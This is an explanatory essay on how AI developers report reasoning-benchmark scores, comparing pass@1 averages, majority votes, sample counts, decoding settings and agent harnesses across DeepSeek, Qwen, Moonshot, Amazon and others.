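The argument for pass@1 is that most people ask a question only once. The blogger leeaao applied it to xAI's chart in *Grok 3*, writing that users expect a good answer on the first try and that a model given 64 tries has an unfair advantage over one given a single try. Pass@1 also shows unreliability that a majority vote hides, as with the distilled Llama-8B.

A majority-vote score is useful to someone who has one important problem and can afford 64 attempts. But the same money might buy a single attempt by a larger model, or a longer chain of thought, so the score is a good guide to spending only if scores for those alternatives appear beside it.

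Even when every model reports pass@1, the models can use different amounts of computation. In the Grok 3 argument, a contributor posting as Teortaxes thought the computation behind o3-mini-high's pass@1 deserved more scrutiny. A high effort setting lets a model reason for longer, so even a single attempt can use a lot of computation. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* noted that nobody outside the companies knew the cost of each score in xAI's charts. Readers would have learned more from the number of tokens each model used per question than from a pass@1 or majority-vote label.

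Pass@1 is the better headline score because it requires fewer assumptions about how people will use the model. A cons@64 score belongs next to it, along with the cons@64 score of every other model in the chart.

DeepSeek treats majority voting as a complement to long reasoning. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting raised R1's score on AIME 2024 by 6.9 points. It reports a smaller gain for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of thought before it answers. With 64 votes, GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, or by about one question.

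DeepSeek also compared R1 and GPT-4o by tokens used. On the 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts uses about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 attempt, but DeepSeek found that it barely improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model with a long chain of thought can detect an error and go back.

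The comparison is good evidence that voting can't replace long reasoning, but weaker evidence that voting only helps reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another non-reasoning model in DeepSeek's table, gained 10.7 points from 64 votes, the same as the distilled 32B model, which rose from 72.6% to 83.3%. The gain from voting depends on how many questions have a correct answer that comes up often but not always, and GPT-4o seems to have had very few of these on this exam.

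### Does the gain shrink near the ceiling?

Majority voting should help most when a model's pass@1 score is in the middle of the range, because weaker models produce few correct answers and stronger ones have few errors left to fix. The January 2025 tables fit this pattern. The three models that gained more than 20 points had pass@1 scores between 28.9% and 55.5%.

*Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)*, a page on the benchmark-compilation site Wizwand, extends the test to stronger models, with scores dated December 2025 for votes among eight samples. The figures are second-hand, so the small differences call for some caution. The fifth column divides the gain from voting by the points the model was missing on pass@1. In the last column, a separate model that checks solutions presumably influences the vote.

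| Model | Pass@1 | Vote of 8 | Gain | Share of missing points | Vote of 8 with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 1.3 | 28% | 98.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.0 | 13% | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 1.2 | 9% | 90.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0 | 78.3 | 8.3 | 28% | 80.0 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 55.9 | 63.8 | 7.9 | 18% | 68.0 |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 44.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 11% | 57.8 |
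| Distilled Qwen-7B | 39.1 | 49.2 | 10.1 | 17% | 55.4 |

The three models scoring above 87% gained about a point each from majority voting, and the four at 70% or below gained 6 to 10 points. All three gains near the top are small, though no single one is convincing on its own because one point is less than half a question.

The gain shows no such trend when measured as a share of the missing points. It ranges from 9% to 28% among the strong models and from 11% to 28% among the others. Voting seems to remove a similar fraction of the errors in both groups, and strong models have fewer errors to remove. A voted score can therefore do little to separate the leading models on an exam where they score above 90%. The same models could again gain many points from voting if the exam were harder.

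These gains aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's because both the exam and the number of samples differ. The distilled 7B gained 27.8 points on AIME 2024 with 64 samples and 10.1 points here with eight. A vote over eight samples is more likely to miss an answer that the model gives only slightly more often than any other.

The verifier column shows that plain voting leaves some correct answers unused, since checking solutions improved on the ordinary vote for all seven models, by 1.6 to 7.8 points. Such methods can also make some answers worse, even when the total score rises. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts "rescues", where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with the correct one, and "regressions", where it does the opposite. The study tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, using further reasoning by the same model,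 programs that the tester runs, and reasoning by a different model. Using a different model could improve a weaker one, but the comparisons did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

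## Did Qwen and the other open-weight labs report in the same way?

Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported its mathematics scores almost exactly as DeepSeek did, but without the majority votes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, also averaged repeated attempts, but it used fewer samples and labeled the scores more clearly. By 2026, the score tables published with new models mostly covered agent tests, in which a model carries out a long task with tools. Labs repeat those tests far less often and list many of the scores without a run count.

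### Qwen's settings in 2025

Qwen released QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in March 2025. Qwen's *Evaluation of QwQ*, the instructions that accompany the test code, recommends 64 samples per question for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, 8 for LiveCodeBench and 1 for IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen gives reducing variance as the reason for repeated sampling. The temperature of 0.6, the top-p value of 0.95 and the limit of 32,768 tokens all match R1's. Qwen also limited the choice of each token to the 40 most probable, which should rarely matter once top-p has removed the unlikely ones.

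Taking fewer samples per problem on LiveCodeBench loses little precision. The period that Qwen tested has 279 problems, according to EvalScope's *Evaluating the QwQ Model* (2025), a guide to a testing toolkit. Eight samples per problem give 2,232 responses, compared with 1,920 for one year of AIME.

QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 69.5% on AIME 2025. Both scores appear to be averages, because a single run or a single majority vote on 30 questions can only produce a multiple of about 3.3 points, and neither score is one.

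Two months later, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen (2025) again averaged 64 samples per AIME question and took 10 per question on GPQA Diamond. Qwen kept the same temperature and top-p but raised the token limit for AIME to 38,912. On Codeforces programming contests, Qwen allowed up to eight independent attempts per problem and converted the results into a rating. If a problem counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, that rating is closer to pass@8 than to pass@1.

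Neither the list of QwQ-32B's scores nor the comparison tables for Qwen3's largest model include a majority-vote score.

### What Qwen3's comparison table hides

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares its largest model with four other reasoning models. These are the AIME scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7 | 81.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
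| Grok 3 | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |

Grok 3 is fourth on AIME 2025 in Qwen's table, with 77.3%. It would have been first with xAI's headline score of 93.3%, which is a majority vote. Qwen used the lower figure, which is the fair one to compare with its own averages. xAI must have averaged several runs to get 77.3%, because a single run on the test's 30 questions could score 76.7% or 80.0% but nothing in between. The table does not show how many runs were averaged.

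The o1 row is harder to interpret because Qwen does not identify which version of o1 it lists. Qwen's table gives o1 74.3% on AIME 2024, 5.5 points behind R1, while DeepSeek's January 2025 table gave o1-1217 79.2%, practically tied with R1. The 74.3% is almost the score that OpenAI published for the September 2024 version of o1.

Even for the same open-weight model, two published averages can differ by about 12 points. Qwen lists the 70B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 at 56.3% on AIME 2025, while Wizwand's compilation lists it at 44.0%. Sampling error is at most about 3 points with eight samples per question, so it can't explain the difference. The testers probably used different prompts, token limits or software. For QwQ-32B, the same two sources agree to within half a point.

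Some rows use different rules for different models. On BFCL, a test of calling software tools, Qwen ran all its own models in one format. For some rivals, it took the higher of their scores in two formats from the public leaderboard. This favours the rivals slightly, so it doesn't undermine Qwen's lead on that test (70.8 to o1's 67.8).

### Moonshot and Amazon

Moonshot's labels are less ambiguous than DeepSeek's. The model card for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from late 2025, reports "avg@32", the average of 32 runs, for AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition. When the model could run Python, Moonshot averaged 16 runs instead. Moonshot took the closed models' scores from their developers' posts, so the labels describe only Moonshot's own scores.

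The table below lists the sample counts and labels. It includes Amazon's Nova Premier, a closed model, because Amazon later released an open-weight one.

| Model | Attempts per question | Label or description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 on AIME and GPQA Diamond; 16 on MATH-500; 8 on LiveCodeBench | pass@1 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 on AIME; 8 on LiveCodeBench; 1 on IFEval | Score with no label |
| Qwen3 | 64 on AIME; 10 on GPQA Diamond | Average accuracy |
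| Nova Premier | 5 on AIME 2025 | Average exact-match accuracy |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 on AIME; 16 on AIME with Python; 8 on IMO-AnswerBench | avg@32, avg@16, avg@8 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 on PostTrainBench and most vision tests; 5 on ZeroBench | Average of three runs; pass@5 |
| Amazon Ergo | No count in the benchmark table | pass@1 |

NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 also averaged 64 samples on AIME. DeepSeek itself went down to 16 for R1-0528.

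Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026 with a table of results on more than 40 tests, but AIME is not among them. The exam has become too easy to separate leading models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists AIME results for many recent models, most of which solved 26 to 29 of the 30 problems. Kimi K3 solved 28, and both DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Qwen3.8 Max solved 29. A one-question difference between such models means very little, even when the tester averages carefully.

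Moonshot still averages some results. The card for Kimi K3 gives three-run averages for nearly all the vision tests and for PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains another model. Moonshot used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, compared with DeepSeek's 0.6. The 93.5% on GPQA Diamond must be an average too, because one run of 198 questions could give 93.4% or 93.9% but not 93.5%. An average of 93.5% requires at least five full runs.

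ZeroBench, a vision test in the same table, is labelled pass@5, so Kimi K3's score of 23.0% without tools is the share of questions it solved at least once in five runs. Moonshot followed the benchmark's official rules, but anyone skimming the table could easily compare that score with the averages around it.

The card reports no majority-vote score and no separate "heavy" mode that combines parallel attempts. Moonshot set Kimi K3's reasoning effort to "max" for every test. The extra computation therefore goes into each attempt, and an averaged score can still require a great deal of it.

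### Long agent tasks

Sixty-four attempts per problem are practical on AIME because each attempt is a single response. An agent may work for many minutes on one task, calling tools and running programs. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight model averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on an internal software engineering test. At that rate, 64 attempts at one task would take about 15 hours of running time and cost about $90.

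Amazon labels its scores on this test and on several public agent tests "pass@1". The table separates Amazon's own runs from scores on independent leaderboards but has no column for the number of runs, so pass@1 on an agent test may mean one attempt per task or an average of several. The card for Kimi K3 also omits the run count for most of its coding and agent tests, although its footnotes describe the software, hardware and outside sources in detail.

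Amazon's table allows one check on Moonshot's figures. Moonshot's October 2026 launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Amazon measured 63.3% for the same model. Both companies rank the three models they share in the same order, with Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Kimi and GPT-6 Astra at about 58%. The 2.4-point difference in Kimi's score could be due to chance or a difference in set-up, and there is no way to tell without run counts.

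Three runs can be enough to rank models when a test is large. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested four models on 420 office tasks, using three kinds of agent software and two interfaces, and ran all 2,520 attempts per model three times. Kimi K3 scored 74.4%, 73.1% and 72.0%, and second-placed GLM-5.2 scored 71.3%, 70.2% and 69.1%. Kimi K3's worst round was better than GLM-5.2's best, and the four models ranked in the same order every time.

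The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter more than repetition. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs under several harnesses:

| Harness | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 92.1 ± 1.1 | 86.1 ± 1.9 | 70.4 ± 0.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 84.9 ± 1.9 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 2.1 |
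| Moonshot's Kimi Code | 92.9 ± 1.2 | 91.0 ± 1.1 | 43.9 ± 4.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 6 points higher than the older K3 with Terminus-2 but 5 points lower with mini-SWE-agent. Kimi K2.6 scores around 30 points lower when it is run with Moonshot's own harness. More runs would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't show which harness gives the right ranking. For an agent test, a developer should report the harness first, then the number of runs.

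Moonshot usually names the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran Kimi K3 with Kimi Code and gave each rival its best score across harnesses. On DeepSWE, a coding test, the choice of harness hardly mattered: Kimi K3 scored 67.5% with Kimi Code and 67.3% with mini-SWE-agent. In *Thanks for the Strong Improvements in Coding and Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a discussion of Kimi K2.6, the user mfzzzzzz asked whether Moonshot had kept to each task's time and resource limits and whether it could share the logs. A time limit affects an agent's score much as a token limit affects an AIME score, and averaging doesn't correct for either.

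### Outside evaluators and research papers

Toolkits have made averaging easy. OpenCompass' *Tutorial for Evaluating Reasoning Models* provides a ready-made configuration for DeepSeek's distilled models that runs AIME 2024 eight times and averages the results. It warns that scores may still fluctuate by 1 to 3 points, which can affect how models compare. In its own results, the 14B and 32B models tie at 74.2%, whereas DeepSeek's averages over 64 samples put the 32B ahead by 2.9 points. OpenCompass also uses a language model to check the answers, which may credit some that a simpler program would miss.

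*Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, from the documentation for another toolkit, AISBench, defines average accuracy, pass@k and cons@k separately. A tester can calculate all three from one set of responses, so reporting them together takes almost no extra work.

A score labelled as an average may also come from only one response per question. EvalScope's guide to QwQ-32B reports its results under "AveragePass@1", but the example generates a single response to each question. Its AIME 2024 score of 80%, or 24 questions out of 30, is very close to Qwen's 79.5%, but a second run could easily have differed by a question or two. In a chart of its MAI-Thinking-1 model's training, Microsoft AI (2026) uses "pass@1 average" to mean an average over three adjacent checkpoints, which smooths out changes in the model as well as random variation from sampling.

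Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, seems to have averaged AIME scores too. The evidence is second-hand. *First-step Evaluation Report*, which follows the company's method, takes 10 samples for each AIME 2025 question and calls the average over all 300 responses pass@1. The company has since turned to other tests. The ten in version 4.3.2 of its index, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, are mostly agent tests or professional work and do not include AIME.

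Researchers who train smaller models still report AIME scores averaged over several samples. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a paper on distillation, defines Avg@K with the same formula that DeepSeek used for pass@1. K is 16 for AIME, 10 for LiveCodeBench, 4 for GPQA Diamond and 1 for MATH-500, with a temperature of 1.0. With 16 samples, the score on one year's AIME has a sampling error of up to 2.3 points.

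Systems that combine several attempts also need repeated runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics contest entry built on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, that made eight attempts at each of 50 problems. In 21 runs with identical settings, the system solved between 34 and 42 problems, averaging 39.3. Reporting only the best run would give a score of 84% instead of the 79% average.

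### Did the labs copy DeepSeek?

The evidence that a lab copied R1's settings is strongest for Qwen. Before R1 came out, users of QwQ-32B-Preview could not reproduce its published score on GPQA. In the thread *Can't reproduce the evaluation result of GPQA dataset*, started by Rinn000, one user reported 37%, against a published score of over 60%, and another asked whether Qwen had used greedy decoding or sampling. Qwen released QwQ-32B in March 2025 with the same temperature, top-p, token limit and number of AIME samples as R1. Its model card advises against greedy decoding because it leads to "endless repetitions", a phrase that also appears in DeepSeek's README. The front page of Qwen's code repository, *QwQ*, has a stronger warning: "Do NOT use Greedy decoding under any circumstances!"

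Qwen does not credit DeepSeek for any of this, but its model card presents QwQ-32B as a competitor to R1, and a developer who wants a direct comparison has good reason to use its rival's settings. Four matching values within two months are unlikely to be a coincidence. User complaints may explain why Qwen published its test code, but they don't explain why it chose those values.

OpenCompass clearly followed DeepSeek's example, since its tutorial is for the R1 series and its configuration file has DeepSeek-R1 in the name. Independent developers were also quick to use averaged scores. In February 2025, *Replication of Still 1.5 Preview AIME* (michaelzhiluo, 2025) challenged another group's claim of 39% on AIME. The best average over 16 samples was 33.1%, which michaelzhiluo attributed to a lucky seed, and a commenter in the same thread reported that an average over 64 samples never exceeded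 32%.

The evidence suggests that the other labs used a similar method without copying DeepSeek's. Moonshot chose different sample counts, a different label and, for Kimi K3, a different temperature. The technical report for Amazon's Nova Premier describes sampling five responses per AIME problem and averaging "exact match accuracy". It uses the name Pass@1 only for programming tests, where the term originated. Scores on a 30-question exam can vary between runs, so labs had a reason to average them even without DeepSeek's example.
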